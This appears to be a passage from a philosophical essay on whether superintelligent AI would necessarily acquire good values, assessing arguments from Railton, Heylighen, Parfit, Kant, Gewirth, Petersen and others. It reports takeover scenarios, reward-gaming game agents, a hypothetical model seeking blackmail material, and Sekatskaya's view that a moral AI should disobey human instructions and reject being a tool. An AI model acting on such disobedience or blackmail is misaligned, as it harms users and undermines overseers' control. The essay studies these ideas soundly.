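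This is a good answer to the evidence about understanding other minds, since a con artist may understand his victim very well. It is a weaker answer to the evidence about trust and cooperation, which are dispositions to act. Railton argues that a child without them would learn much less, so they come closer to the kind of motive Dung asks for, one that a mind must have to acquire an ability.

Even so, a learner could cooperate without caring about anyone for their own sake, and it has to cooperate only for as long as cooperation teaches it something. Railton acknowledges that manipulative people can be intelligent and successful, although he cites research on psychopaths that links a lack of moral sensitivity with poor planning. He answers that manipulators exploit a community of honest people and could not build one. He gives the example of self-driving cars, which would learn to drive safely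 much faster if they pooled their data than if each kept its data for its own advantage.

The distinction between building a community and exploiting one matters for AI because humanity has already built the community and written down much of what it learned. A machine trained on those writings benefits from centuries of cooperation without having cooperated with anybody. A group of machines might also pool their knowledge and exclude us. Railton acknowledges a similar problem in infants' social learning, in which they come to favour people they see as members of their own group.

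Railton hopes that superintelligent machines would see that humans are more valuable as partners than "as peons or fodder", especially if the machines had grown up socially among us. Without that upbringing, the hope depends on our having something to offer, and a much more capable machine might not need it. According to a post on the Practical Ethics blog, Railton later left open whether artificial systems could develop socially and cognitively as humans do. If his hypothesis is right, communities need some cooperative values to learn well, and a mind that grows up as we do will usually share them, but it does not follow that every intelligent mind needs good values.

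### Heylighen and the frame problem

Pearce connects intelligence with fellow feeling by including both in his definition of superintelligence. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen (2026) tries to derive a connection between intelligence and values from the limits of computation.

Suppose a robot describes a town by 30 features, each either present or absent. The town then has 2<sup>30</sup> possible states, or about 1.07 billion, and every further feature doubles the number. The number of possible action sequences grows even faster. Heylighen uses the example of chess, which is far simpler than a town. With about 30 possible moves at each turn and 60 turns in a game, there are 30<sup>60</sup> possible sequences, or about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>. That is more than the number of particles in the universe, and no computer could examine them all.

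He calls this the frame problem, a term that originally had a narrower meaning. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025), John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes used it for the problem of how a reasoning system could deal efficiently with all the facts that an action leaves unchanged. For example, a robot that paints a door should not have to check whether the ceiling is still there. The philosopher Daniel Dennett later treated it as a broader problem about knowledge. Heylighen means the broader problem, that a mind cannot consider everything that might matter.

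Heylighen argues that living things avoid the problem because their values direct their attention. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before any poison can kill it. The taste serves as both a prediction that the berry will cause illness and a valuation of the berry as bad. Vision similarly picks out dangers and opportunities and filters out most of the rest. Evolution built up many such filters, and he thinks that none of them calculates a single overall utility.

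Heylighen argues that language models get their filters from human writing. A model learns from billions of texts which words plausibly come next, and the writers' values influence what is plausible. Given the words "Killing innocent people is", it will very probably continue with "wrong" or "evil". Training on human feedback strengthens this tendency. Because the model acquires human knowledge and values together, Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to it. He says that if a user asks for a system that maximises paperclip production, the model will search for materials and machinery but will never propose using human flesh. In his view, that idea is too alien to anything in its training, except perhaps the commentaries on Bostrom's thought experiment.

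A company could try to force a machine to care only about paperclips. Heylighen thinks this would bring back the frame problem, because the machine would have lost the filters it used to decide what to ignore. It would need to list every possible obstacle to its plans, including termites, sunspots and nesting birds. It would also have to consider how the remedies interact, since replacing wood with metal keeps out termites but introduces the risk of rust. The list has no end, so he considers it astronomically unlikely that such a machine could become powerful enough to exterminate us.

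### What a sense of relevance rules out

Heylighen is right that a mind needs some way of ignoring most of the world, but a paperclip-maker could have one too. Suppose it has learned from experience that only five of the town's 30 features matter for its purposes: steel, electricity, factory space, transport and whether the police are likely to interfere. It then has 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32, combinations to consider. A machine whose goal is to treat the sick might attend to five different features and would also have 32. Each machine can avoid the explosion of combinations without sharing the other's goal.

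Chess programs show that this is possible in a small domain. Their only goal is to win, and they play far better than any human without examining anything like 10<sup>88</sup> games, because they can estimate which positions are promising. Heylighen would answer that such shortcuts do not carry over from chess to other problems. That is a fair reply, and a general sense of relevance may have to come from something as broad as human culture. But a sense of relevance learned from people can serve many aims. For example, a warehouse manager who knows what matters for storing medicines could use nearly all of that knowledge to store stolen goods.

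Some of Heylighen's own examples suggest the same. He wants developers to train models to refuse requests for bomb instructions or blackmail notes, which would be unnecessary if their knowledge could serve only decent purposes. He also imagines a model that tries to help a user who is about to lose his job by looking for incriminating evidence to blackmail the boss. Blackmail is a familiar way of getting what one wants, unlike turning people into paperclips, so a filter that passes whatever is plausible to human common sense could let it through. Heylighen thinks plans for murder or theft are very unlikely to appear in the texts models learn from, but crime novels and histories of conquest are full of them.

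The source of the filter may also change during training. If developers reward a model for completing tasks, training will favour steps that succeed, including some that no human author would have thought of. Dung's video-game systems that collected points by moving in circles had learned what was relevant to their reward, which differed from what their designers cared about.

Heylighen overestimates what his argument about the endless list of obstacles proves. No machine could find the best possible plan for making paperclips, but a dangerous machine needs only a plan that works. Bank robbers sometimes succeed without considering the possibility of a meteorite strike. The best possible plan for relieving poverty is just as impossible to compute, so the difficulty does not favor good goals over bad ones.

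Language models have also not entirely avoided the frame problem. *ProRAC* (2025), a paper on how models reason about actions, reports that they sometimes lose track of the state of objects or overlook an action's indirect effects, and connects these errors with the frame problem and related problems in classical AI. The errors mostly concern the older, narrower version of the frame problem. They count only a little against Heylighen's account of relevance, since a model may know that an object matters and still lose track of where it is.

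In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor argues that since perfect rationality is not feasible in a complex environment, the orthogonality thesis can at most say that a limited mind could have any goal it is able to compute with. This is a reasonable restriction on Armstrong's argument from AIXI, which no computer could run. But it doesn't favour better goals. Counting paperclips is much easier than estimating how well people's lives are going, so if some goals are too hard for a limited mind to compute with, the humane ones are more likely to be among them.

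Heylighen therefore makes a good case that intelligence needs some values, if a sense of what is relevant counts as a value. A system trained on human writing also seems likely to start with many human values, including bad ones. This makes a language model less likely to care only about paperclips than a system whose goals programmers wrote from scratch. His argument rules out an intelligent system that has a goal and can calculate but has learned nothing about what is relevant to that goal. It does not rule out one that has a strange goal and enough experience to pursue it.

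### Selection for intelligence itself

Heylighen's optimism does not extend to AI agents that can replicate. He says that people select today's models for usefulness, and that a system selected this way has no drive to survive or dominate. But if agents could copy themselves with variations, those that spread best would become more common, whether or not they were useful to us. They might then evolve values that conflict with ours and compete with us for resources such as electricity. He recommends not giving AI agents the power to replicate.

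*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay, argues that when agents compete and improve themselves in rich environments, those whose goals directly favour greater intelligence and more options will tend to win. Its author grants that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible and that no argument could compel every mind to be moral, but disputes the expectation that a machine which keeps improving itself would stay devoted to some trivial goal left over from its training.

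The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Land. The blog post *Of Machines and Monkeys* quotes his attack on the view that values stand above intelligence and are independent of it. Bostrom expects many agents to share certain instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources. Land thinks selection turns these into final goals.

According to the essay, a trivial goal would be a handicap in this competition because it takes effort to maintain. A machine that wanted to make paperclips would have to keep translating the human concept of a paperclip into new terms as its understanding of physics changed. It would also have to resist changes to its own motives that would make it more adaptable, and go on treating paperclips as its final goal even after discovering that it had acquired the goal by accident. A rival that simply wanted to become more capable would not have to do any of this.

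How much this matters depends on how much growth the paperclip maximiser loses and how long the contest lasts. Suppose the maximiser and a rival start with equal resources. The rival's resources grow by 10 percent a year, while the maximiser's grow by 9.9 percent because it uses a little on translation. The rival would need about 2,500 years to become ten times as large. If the maximiser's growth were only 9 percent, it would take about 250 years. A maximiser that began with ten times its rival's resources would stay ahead for the same 2,500 or 250 years, and it might use that lead to end the competition.

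The essay's author sees the crux as the possibility that a machine with a foolish goal could win once and then prevent any rival from arising. The author replies that the winner would still need intelligence to repair itself, watch for new threats and control its own descendants. This is true, but a paperclip maximiser would have every reason to do these things for the sake of paperclips, and it could value intelligence highly as a means to that end for as long as it existed.

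Wanting intelligence for its own sake may even be a disadvantage, because thinking uses time and energy. A machine that loves thinking may keep doing it after it stops being useful, whereas a paperclip maximiser will think only as much as its goal requires. One reader of the essay points out that ants are very successful without being clever, and suggests that vast numbers of simple, fast-changing agents might outcompete very intelligent ones. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct* (2026) adds that general intelligence may harm the beings that have it by creating risks such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

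The essay also appeals to human history. Evolution gave us an urge to explore the next valley, and people now map the radiation left over from the early universe. They have also invented birth control and built monasteries. These examples suggest that aims can change a great deal as minds become more capable. They give less support to the claim that aims converge on intelligence, because people have used their intelligence for prayer, gambling, chess and much else, and most have not made becoming cleverer their main purpose.

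To its credit, the essay lists findings that would count against its argument. One would be that increasingly capable models keep their literal training targets even as their understanding of the world changes greatly. Another would be that, in complex environments, agents with rigid, narrow goals routinely beat agents that optimise for intelligence.

*Against Coercion* (2026) considers a more hopeful possibility, that an AI might adopt the moral values that evolved in humans as part of its own worldview. Railton cites game theory research showing that agents who cooperate first and then return the cooperation they receive can spread through a population and hold out against opportunists. But such agents cooperate with those who can return the favour, so machines that evolved this way might have no reason to cooperate with us.

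The selection argument gives at most a reason to expect certain values to become common under prolonged competition. It does not show that a mind needs those values to be intelligent. According to the essay, those values are also unlikely to be friendly to humans. A machine that wanted above all to become more intelligent would have uses for our land and electricity, just as a paperclip maximiser would.

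## Whether reason alone can show that a goal is wrong

A mind that became intelligent without good values might still reason its way to them, but only if some goals are mistaken in themselves, however well they fit with everything else the mind wants. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a preference that seems mistaken in this way, although it harms only the man who has it.

### Future-Tuesday Indifference

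Parfit imagines a man who cares about his own pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to what he will feel on any future Tuesday. He would choose great suffering next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs. He knows that the pain on Tuesday will be far worse and that he will feel it himself. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

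*Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) reports that Parfit took the example to show that some final goals are simply irrational. Agony gives the person who will suffer it a reason to avoid it, and the name of the day makes no difference to how it feels. The man's beliefs are true and he may be good at choosing means, so his failure must be one of substantive rationality. If there are reasons against his preference, there may also be reasons against filling the world with paperclips.

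A follower of Hume would answer that the man is only odd. Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. On this view, reason can tell the man what the operation will feel like and when it will happen, but whether this matters to him depends on his desires. The expected-utility rule can represent him as easily as anyone else. Suppose he ranks plans by

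$$U = -\sum_{d} w_d \times \text{pain}_d$$

where *d* runs over future days and *w<sub>d</sub>* is how much he cares about each one. Most people would give every day next week a weight of about 1, but he gives Tuesday a weight of 0. An operation that causes 100 units of pain on Tuesday therefore scores 0, while one that causes 1 unit on Wednesday scores −1, so he books the Tuesday operation. Parfit would say that the zero is a mistake, but nothing in the formula shows that it is.

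A blog post from Oxford University Press (2015) applies the Humean view to machines. Superintelligence might emerge from programs for fighting wars, proving theorems or comforting lonely people. The post suggests that it would be ridiculous to expect such different beings to want the same things, however much they knew.

Sharon Street, another philosopher, defends the man's rationality by considering what his life would be like. She imagines a woman called Hortense who schedules painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. Hortense knows that on Tuesday she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to plot against her Tuesday self, who will know every detail of the plan. She might hire thugs to drag her to the hospital, for example. Richard Chappell, in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), points out that such fundamental changes of preference complicate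 the example. We may think Hortense irrational because her preferences conflict from one day to the next, rather than because of what she is indifferent to.

Street also describes someone whose mind changes every Tuesday so that he still feels pain but is as untroubled by it as the Buddha. He can ignore pain on future Tuesdays without inner conflict. Petersen agrees that this person is coherent, but thinks he is really avoiding the distress that pain normally causes. He avoids that distress on every day of the week, so his preference no longer looks strange.

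But we can change the example to remove the conflict and keep the distress. Imagine a man who screams through his operation and hates it, but still doesn't wish he had chosen Wednesday, because the pain falls on a Tuesday. His plans are consistent from one day to the next. If he still seems irrational, as he probably does to most people, then rationality requires more than consistency. A Humean will reply that we are only noticing how different he is from us.

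Bostrom takes no side in this dispute, because his thesis requires only that such a man could be highly intelligent. Petersen objects that Bostrom expects intelligent agents to preserve their final goals, but Hortense's goals change twice a week. The objection seems only partly fair, since the changes happen to her and she plots to resist them.

A more intelligent Hortense might behave quite normally. Suppose the anaesthetic, which Street also mentions as an option, costs £200 and the thugs charge £500. Hortense would do better to pay for the anaesthetic. Good planning would then have improved her conduct but not her values, since she would still care nothing about Tuesday's pain for its own sake.

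Parfit's example concerns how people should treat their own futures. Even if he is right, someone could care equally about every day of his own life and not at all about anyone else's. Showing that cruelty or paperclip-making is irrational takes a further argument.

### Kant's test of universal law

Immanuel Kant thought that reason alone could tell us how to treat other people. His test applies to maxims, the principles on which people act. He held that we should act only on those we could at the same time will everyone to act on, as if they were laws of nature.

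One of Kant's examples is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, although he knows he never will. His maxim is to make false promises whenever he needs money. This works only because other people generally keep their promises. If everyone acted on his maxim, nobody would believe such promises and his own would get him nothing, so he cannot consistently will both his plan and a world in which everyone does the same.

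Another example is a comfortable man who decides never to help anybody. A world in which nobody helps anyone is possible, but Kant argues that this man could not rationally will it, because he will sometimes need help himself.

Some of a paperclip maximiser's conduct would fail the test. The machine could not, for instance, will that everyone lie whenever lying produces more paperclips, because its own lies would then stop working. But its central maxim, to turn whatever it can into paperclips, appears to pass. A world in which every agent did the same is possible, and the machine would want it. Kant's test is best at identifying people who make exceptions for themselves, but this machine would agree to be melted down if that yielded more paperclips than keeping it running. Nor would the argument about needing help apply to a machine powerful enough never to need any.

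Kant also held that we must never treat rational beings merely as means, which forbids turning people into paperclips. He regarded this principle as another version of the same law. His critics doubt that being rational is enough to commit an agent to it, and the paperclip maximiser gives that doubt some support.

A machine might also accept that its lie fails Kant's test and tell it anyway, because the lie works as long as other people keep their promises. Kant would call this irrational, but telling the lie could still maximize the machine's expected utility. His conclusion depends on rationality meaning more than choosing effective means.

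Christine Korsgaard is perhaps the best modern defender of this tradition, which, as Petersen describes it, holds that an agent becomes ethical simply by seeking a consistent policy for acting in the world. Allan Gibbard replied that a Caligula who wants as much suffering in the world as possible could be thoroughly coherent. Such a man could be willing to be tortured himself, since that would add to the total suffering.

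### Gewirth's argument from agency

In 1978 the American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive morality from what every agent must accept simply because it acts for a purpose. By "well-being" he meant the conditions that successful action requires, such as life, health and basic resources. In a simplified form, the agent reasons as follows:

1. I act to achieve a purpose, so I regard that purpose as good.
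2. I cannot achieve it, or almost any other purpose, without freedom and well-being.
3. So I must have freedom and well-being.
4. So I have a right to them, and others ought not to take them from me.
5. I have this right simply because I am an agent with purposes.
6. So every other agent with purposes has the same right.
7. So I ought to respect other agents' freedom and well-being as well as my own.

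Gewirth called the conclusion the Principle of Generic Consistency. If the argument works, it should apply to a paperclip maximiser, which has a purpose and needs energy, working parts and freedom to act. The machine could not then deny our rights without contradicting itself.

Many critics think the argument fails between steps 3 and 4, because needing something does not give anyone a right to it. A chess player who needs her queen to win will try to keep it, but she doesn't have to believe that her opponent ought not to take it. Alasdair MacIntyre objected that claiming a right makes sense only where people already have socially established rules, whereas people can need things without them.

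Gewirth replied that if the agent does not claim the right, it must allow that others may take its freedom, which contradicts its belief that it must have freedom. But "may" can mean either that no rule forbids the act or that the agent is content with it. The chess player accepts that no rule forbids her opponent to take her queen, but she is not content to lose it, so she doesn't contradict herself.

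Other critics accept step 4 but object to what follows. Because the agent based its claim on what it needs for its own purposes, consistency requires it to admit that every other agent has an equally good basis for such a claim, but not obviously to care about those claims. A machine that wants the electricity from a power station could admit that the people in the nearby town need it just as much and still take it.

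Gewirth's defenders, especially Deryck Beyleveld, have answered these objections at length, but the argument has never been generally accepted. Arguments of this type also apply only to some agents. The post from Oxford University Press notes that even if all rational agents with conscious goals and plans had to agree on values, a short-sighted machine might be extremely good at achieving its goals without being such an agent.

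Kant held that a fully rational being would be fully moral. According to David Chalmers, if Kant was right and intelligence brings that kind of rationality, then as machines design ever more intelligent successors, those successors should also become more moral. On a Humean view, they could have any values, however intelligent they became.

Chalmers sees a drawback to the Kantian possibility, which is that later machines able to see that some values are irrational may reject the ones we gave their predecessors. That would make it harder for us to determine how they behave. He leans towards Hume but is not certain. He also allows that Kant may have meant a kind of rationality that already includes morality, in which case a machine could be highly intelligent without being rational in that sense.

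### The argument from moral truth

Moral realists do not have to derive morality from agency. They can argue that a superintelligence would discover moral truths, much as it would discover truths about physics, and then act on them. Dung and Häggström both discuss arguments of this kind. Spelled out in full, the argument is:

1. There are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks about them.
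2. A superintelligence would know these truths.
3. Whoever judges that an act is morally required is motivated to do it.
4. In a superintelligence, this motive would prevail over all others.
5. So a superintelligence would act morally.

The conclusion follows if all four premises are true. Häggström calls this requirement the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He remarks that a universe that met it would be beautifully benign, since its laws would guarantee that any sufficiently intelligent arrangement of matter tries to make things better. This is a reason to examine each premise closely, though it doesn't refute the argument.

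Moral realism is the view that there are moral truths independent of what anyone believes. It fits the way people argue about ethics, as if there were something to get right. It would also explain why there seems to be something wrong with indifference to agony on Tuesdays. Its opponents point to persistent moral disagreement and to the difficulty of saying what kind of fact a moral fact could be. People who reject realism can still have firm moral convictions. Häggström cites the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who says he is as certain as any realist that it is wrong to stamp on babies. But if there are no independent moral truths, a superintelligence cannot discover them, so if it shared Blackburn's conviction, it would have to be for some other reason.

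**Would a superintelligence know moral truths?** *Against Coercion*, by Maria Sekatskaya, compares ethics with mathematics. A human, an AI and an extraterrestrial can all prove the same theorem, so if moral truths are real in the same way, they might all arrive at the same ethics. Sekatskaya concludes only that there is a decent chance of this, because nobody knows exactly how to discover moral truths. Mathematicians can check a proof, but in ethics we mostly test principles against our judgments about particular cases, and those judgments may be wrong too.

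Evolution gives us a reason to doubt our moral judgments. Natural selection favoured beliefs that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Someone who sees three lions enter a cave and two leave is more likely to survive if he correctly believes that one is still inside, so selection favours getting small sums right. But a parent who believes that she ought to look after her children will tend to leave more descendants whether or not that belief is true. Sharon Street and Richard Joyce, among others, have argued on such evolutionary grounds that we cannot simply assume our moral judgments track independent truths.

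A superintelligence would not have evolved as we did, but that may not make its moral judgments more reliable than ours. If it learned its ethics from human writing, it would start with our judgments and any distortions in them. If it learned no ethics from us, it is unclear what its moral reasoning would start from.

Realists can answer that people have also learned advanced mathematics, which did nothing for our ancestors' survival, so general reasoning can take us beyond what evolution selected for. We can also notice and correct biases, such as neglecting strangers because they are far away. This reply makes moral knowledge seem possible, but it does not show that every intelligent mind would acquire it. Two minds that reason equally well from different starting points might each work out a coherent system of ethics, without necessarily finding anything in it that showed it to be false.

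**Moral judgment motivates.** This view is called motivational internalism. Suppose a friend says she now believes eating meat is wrong, but she keeps ordering steak without any reluctance. We would probably doubt that she meant it, and internalists can explain why. Externalists reply that she might mean it and not care. They think moral judgments usually move people because most people already want to do what is right. On their view, a machine without that desire would not be moved by its moral judgments.

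Dung notes that many internalists accept only a conditional version of internalism, on which a moral judgment motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. A paperclip maximiser is not psychologically normal. Whether it is practically rational depends on what "practically rational" means, and "hyper-rationality" is ambiguous in the same way.

A moral motive may not prevail. Many internalists accept that it can lose to a stronger one, such as an addict's craving for heroin. A superintelligence may have excellent self-control, but that would help it carry out whichever plan it prefers overall, and that plan might be to make paperclips.

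In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya distinguishes recognising an obligation from being compelled to fulfil it. Free agents can break moral laws, unlike laws of physics, which is why we can blame them when they do. Yet she also predicts that an AI that is a genuine moral agent will follow the objective moral truth if there is one. This prediction is hard to reconcile with her distinction, because if moral agents must be free to break moral laws, being a moral agent cannot guarantee that a machine will follow them.

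### What philosophers believe

Many specialists accept some of these premises. Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, report the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. Dung gives the results for metaethicists, who study the nature of moral judgments. Among them, 65.35 percent accept or lean towards moral realism, compared with 25.88 percent for anti-realism. They are more evenly divided on motivation, with 41.18 percent for internalism and 44.80 percent for externalism.

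Philosophers in general give similar answers. Of the 1,429 who answered PhilPapers' *Moral motivation* question, 41.01 percent favored internalism and 39.33 percent favored externalism. In a comment on Daily Nous' *What Philosophers Believe*, Marcus Arvan puts realism at 62.1 percent.

If the same metaethicists answered both questions, the share who accept both realism and internalism could be anywhere from about 6.5 percent to about 41 percent. It would be about 27 percent (0.6535 × 0.4118) if realists were as likely as anyone else to be internalists. Dung thinks it is clear that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, which would put the share below 27 percent.

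Arvan wonders whether most realists in the survey think of moral facts as part of the natural world, which could explain this. If moral facts were facts about what makes people's lives go well, a superintelligence could learn them much as it learns medicine, so the premise about knowledge becomes more plausible. But one can know a great deal about this without wanting to improve people's lives, so the premise about motivation becomes less plausible.

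The proportion of philosophers who accept both views would not be the probability that the argument is sound, because the survey did not cover whether moral truths are knowable or whether moral motives always override other motives. A philosopher who accepts internalism may also mean one of its weaker versions.

### The amoralist

Dung argues that the conclusion does not follow even if the strongest version of internalism is true, on which a sincere moral judgment always motivates the person who makes it. His reply relies on the amoralist, someone who understands moral theory very well but doesn't care about morality. An amoralist might be a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers on ethics and gives good advice, but never feels any inclination to follow it. Some psychopaths may be real examples.

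Strong internalists usually accept that there are people like this, but deny that they sincerely judge anything to be right or wrong. According to R. M. Hare, amoralists may use moral words in an "inverted commas" sense, so that when the professor calls an act wrong, he means only that other people call it wrong. Other internalists say that amoralists don't properly grasp moral concepts. In either case, internalism is a claim about what should count as a moral judgment, so it doesn't predict what will happen to a mind's motives as it becomes more intelligent.

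Strong internalism allows for a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. It implies only that the machine was not making a genuine moral judgment, which Dung says is not comforting.

His reply shows that the argument from moral truth relies on two ideas of moral knowledge. If moral knowledge is the ability to answer ethical questions correctly, a superintelligence would probably have it, but so does the amoralist, who isn't motivated by it. If moral knowledge instead requires genuine moral judgments, and these always motivate whoever makes them, we can no longer assume that a superintelligence would have it.

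A machine could predict which acts we would condemn, and even which acts are in fact wrong, without condemning any of them. In the same way, a colour-blind scientist with an instrument that measures the wavelength of light can sort red objects from green ones as accurately as anyone, although she has never seen the difference. Perhaps there is something about red that she does not know, but it does not affect her sorting. A realist might insist that a mind with no genuine moral judgments lacks something, and that a superintelligence by definition would not lack it. On that definition the machine is not a superintelligence, but it could be just as powerful as one.

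### Petersen's case for "superethical" machines

Petersen tries to derive ethics without relying on independent moral truths or internalism. He begins by observing that most goals, even making paperclips, are too complicated to write down in advance. Do staples count? What about a paperclip 20 nanometres long, or one in a computer simulation? Does something count as a paperclip if no paper is left for it to hold? Programmers could answer some of these questions beforehand but not all, so the machine would have to learn what its final goal is.

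This creates a puzzle that Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If the machine has a standard for deciding what its goal should be, then meeting that standard seems to have been its real goal all along. If it has no standard, any change in its goal is arbitrary and it has not learned anything. But people do seem to learn better final goals, as when Scrooge comes to value good cheer over money. Petersen answers that a mind can make a vague goal more precise by looking for the version that fits best with its other aims and its beliefs about the world. He thinks this standard of coherence has enough content to guide reasoning but is too formal to count as a goal itself.

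Coherence alone is not enough for ethics, as Gibbard's Caligula shows, so Petersen adds some beliefs he expects any superintelligence to have. A coherent agent's plans have to fit with those of its future selves, and Hortense's do not. But software can be copied, divided and merged, so a machine would not sharply distinguish its future self from a separate successor that carries on its aims.

Petersen extends this reasoning back to the machine's designers. They directed it towards their goals, just as it directs its successors towards its own, so their goals help to determine what its goal is. It would realise that people want paperclips for holding paper and would try to make useful ones. If the designer were a mad scientist bent on revenge, the machine would see that her goals also grew out of other people's and that no sharp line separates hers from theirs. It would end up looking for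 the most coherent way to combine everyone's goals, and Petersen thinks that this is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

The step backwards, which he says is his own addition, seems the weakest. Natural selection shaped us to have descendants, but knowing this does not make people who use contraception incoherent. An agent that learns where its goal came from does not have to adopt the aims of whoever or whatever produced it. The machine might take its designers' intentions into account if its goal were to do what they meant, but then they would already have given it a fairly good goal.

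Combining everyone's goals is also a problem because some people want to hurt others, and there may be many coherent ways to settle the conflict between them and their victims. A machine that always sided with the majority might let a large group exploit a small one. To rule this out, the machine would need some idea of fairness, and Petersen has not shown that coherence provides one.

He estimates about a 30 percent chance that superintelligences will automatically be superethical. Each of his claims may be plausible, but the argument needs all of them to be true. Six independent claims with a probability of 0.8 each, for example, would all be true with a probability of only about 0.26. He also admits that the argument would not apply to a machine whose goal was simple enough to specify in advance. If designers could define a paperclip exactly by its alloy, shape and size, and that goal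 were enough to get a superintelligence started, he thinks we would still be in serious trouble.

### If morality does not favour us

Even if one of these arguments succeeded, we might not like what a moral superintelligence did. If Gewirth were right, it would have to respect our freedom and well-being, but it would not have to obey us. Sekatskaya says a machine would have a duty to disobey us if it found that our instructions conflicted with the moral truth. She expects one such conflict to concern the machine itself, because it might reject any values that treat it as a mere tool.

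Other moral theories could be much worse for us. Häggström discusses Bostrom's example of hedonistic utilitarianism, the theory that we should maximize pleasure minus suffering. If this were the true morality, a superintelligence would have strong moral reasons to turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are very unlikely to be that arrangement, so the machine would use our matter for something better at feeling pleasure. Dung thinks that if our extinction were morally good, we probably ought not to resist it.

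Bostrom suggests a compromise in which we let the machine convert almost all of the accessible universe into hedonium but keep the Milky Way for ourselves and other animals. By his count, that would still leave a hundred billion galaxies to convert, so the sacrifice would be proportionally tiny. But we could insist on this compromise only if we could choose the machine's values. If the machine had discovered that hedonistic utilitarianism was true and could not help acting on it, it would convert our galaxy too.

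## The values we would hold if we reasoned better

If there are moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks, they may require things we would hate, as the hedonium example shows. But better reasoning could improve people's values even without such truths, because people make mistakes about what they care about. A lawyer might work for twenty years to become a judge and realise, a month after her appointment, that she had only wanted to impress her father, who is dead. She doesn't need a theory of ethics to see that she made a mistake, and she could have seen it sooner if she had understood herself better.

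### Values that may already be ours

In *Dispositional theories of value* (2009, reprinted from 1989), the philosopher David Lewis starts from the rough idea that values are whatever we are disposed to value. More exactly, something is a value if we would value it under ideal conditions. He then has to explain what valuing is, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. As Bostrom states Lewis's account, your values are exactly the things you would want to want if you knew fully what they were like and thought about them with complete clarity.

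A smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes he didn't does not value smoking in this sense. Muehlhauser and Helm describe the opposite case, a sociopath called Anthony who reads about the psychology of altruism and wishes he wanted to help people. If he would still wish this once he was fully acquainted with what helping is like, then he values kindness, even though he does not yet feel any.

People can also have values they don't even wish to have. An eight-year-old boy may find falling in love ridiculous. He doesn't want it, and he doesn't want to want it. But if he would want to want it once he knew what it was like, love is already one of his values.

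Bostrom thinks we may be in the boy's position. Because of our present dispositions, some posthuman ways of living may already be values for us, even though we lack the brainpower or the senses to appreciate them. He concludes that people can explore posthuman values without giving up their own. Transhumanists need not favour posthumans over humans. They can say that the right way to favour humans is to help them realise their ideals, some of which may be unattainable with our biology.

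This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that hoping for posthuman values means turning against human ones. It shows that a posthuman's values could be ours, but not that any particular posthuman's are. Suppose Ruth could have either of two operations, both of which would make her far more intelligent. After one, she would devote herself to an art form that no present human can perceive, and after the other, to the hum of electrical transformers. Either way, she would say she had found something wonderful. Perhaps the first operation would only give her the senses to appreciate something she was already disposed to value, while the second would install a new desire. Lewis's theory would then count the art among Ruth's present values and exclude the hum. But it would be very hard to tell which operation revealed a value and which created one, because Ruth can't experience either pursuit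 without the operation, and the operation might itself create the liking.

The theory also makes values relative to whoever has them. If a paperclip maximiser would still want to want paperclips after learning everything, then paperclips are a value for it. Better reasoning might bring out the kindness in Anthony, but it cannot do so in a mind that has no disposition towards kindness.

The theory is also limited in how far it can explain motivation. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), the symposium where Lewis presented it, Michael Smith began with three claims that each seem plausible but together appear inconsistent: moral judgments express beliefs, anyone who makes one necessarily has some motive to act on it, and motives consist partly of desires. A dispositional theory makes these easier to reconcile. If I believe that I would want something after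 thinking clearly, my belief is about my own desires, so it would be odd if it didn't move me at all. But my belief about what you would want need not move me. A superintelligence could therefore know exactly what humanity would want after reflection and have no motive to bring it about.

### Better-informed advisers

Muehlhauser and Helm class Lewis's theory among what philosophers call ideal-preference or full-information theories. In some versions, the ideal self acts as an adviser, and what is good for you is what this fully informed, clear-thinking version of you would want for you as you are now. That can differ from what she would want for herself, because she is in a different position. For example, a version of you who already knew every language would have no use for Spanish lessons, but she might want you to take some.

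*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) extends this idea to the whole of humanity. Yudkowsky now thought designers should give a superintelligence the goal of working out what humanity would want if we knew more and thought faster, and being guided by that.

Yudkowsky's simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. It is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but Yudkowsky says Fred's volition is to have box B, since he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was.

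In a harder case that Yudkowsky considers, Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is doing it to protect people, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he would be horrified by the plan once his hatred faded, Yudkowsky does not count the murder as part of Fred's volition. Being "more the people we wished we were" therefore means losing some of our motives as well as gaining information. Yudkowsky also wants the machine to model people growing up together, because someone who worked out his values alone in a padded cell would miss the influences that make people nicer.

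Extrapolation will not always give a clear answer. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for unpredictability, as when Fred has a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when Fred would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now. At a short distance, he would readily agree after hearing the explanation. At a medium distance, he would need a long education first, and at a long distance he would find the result incomprehensible.

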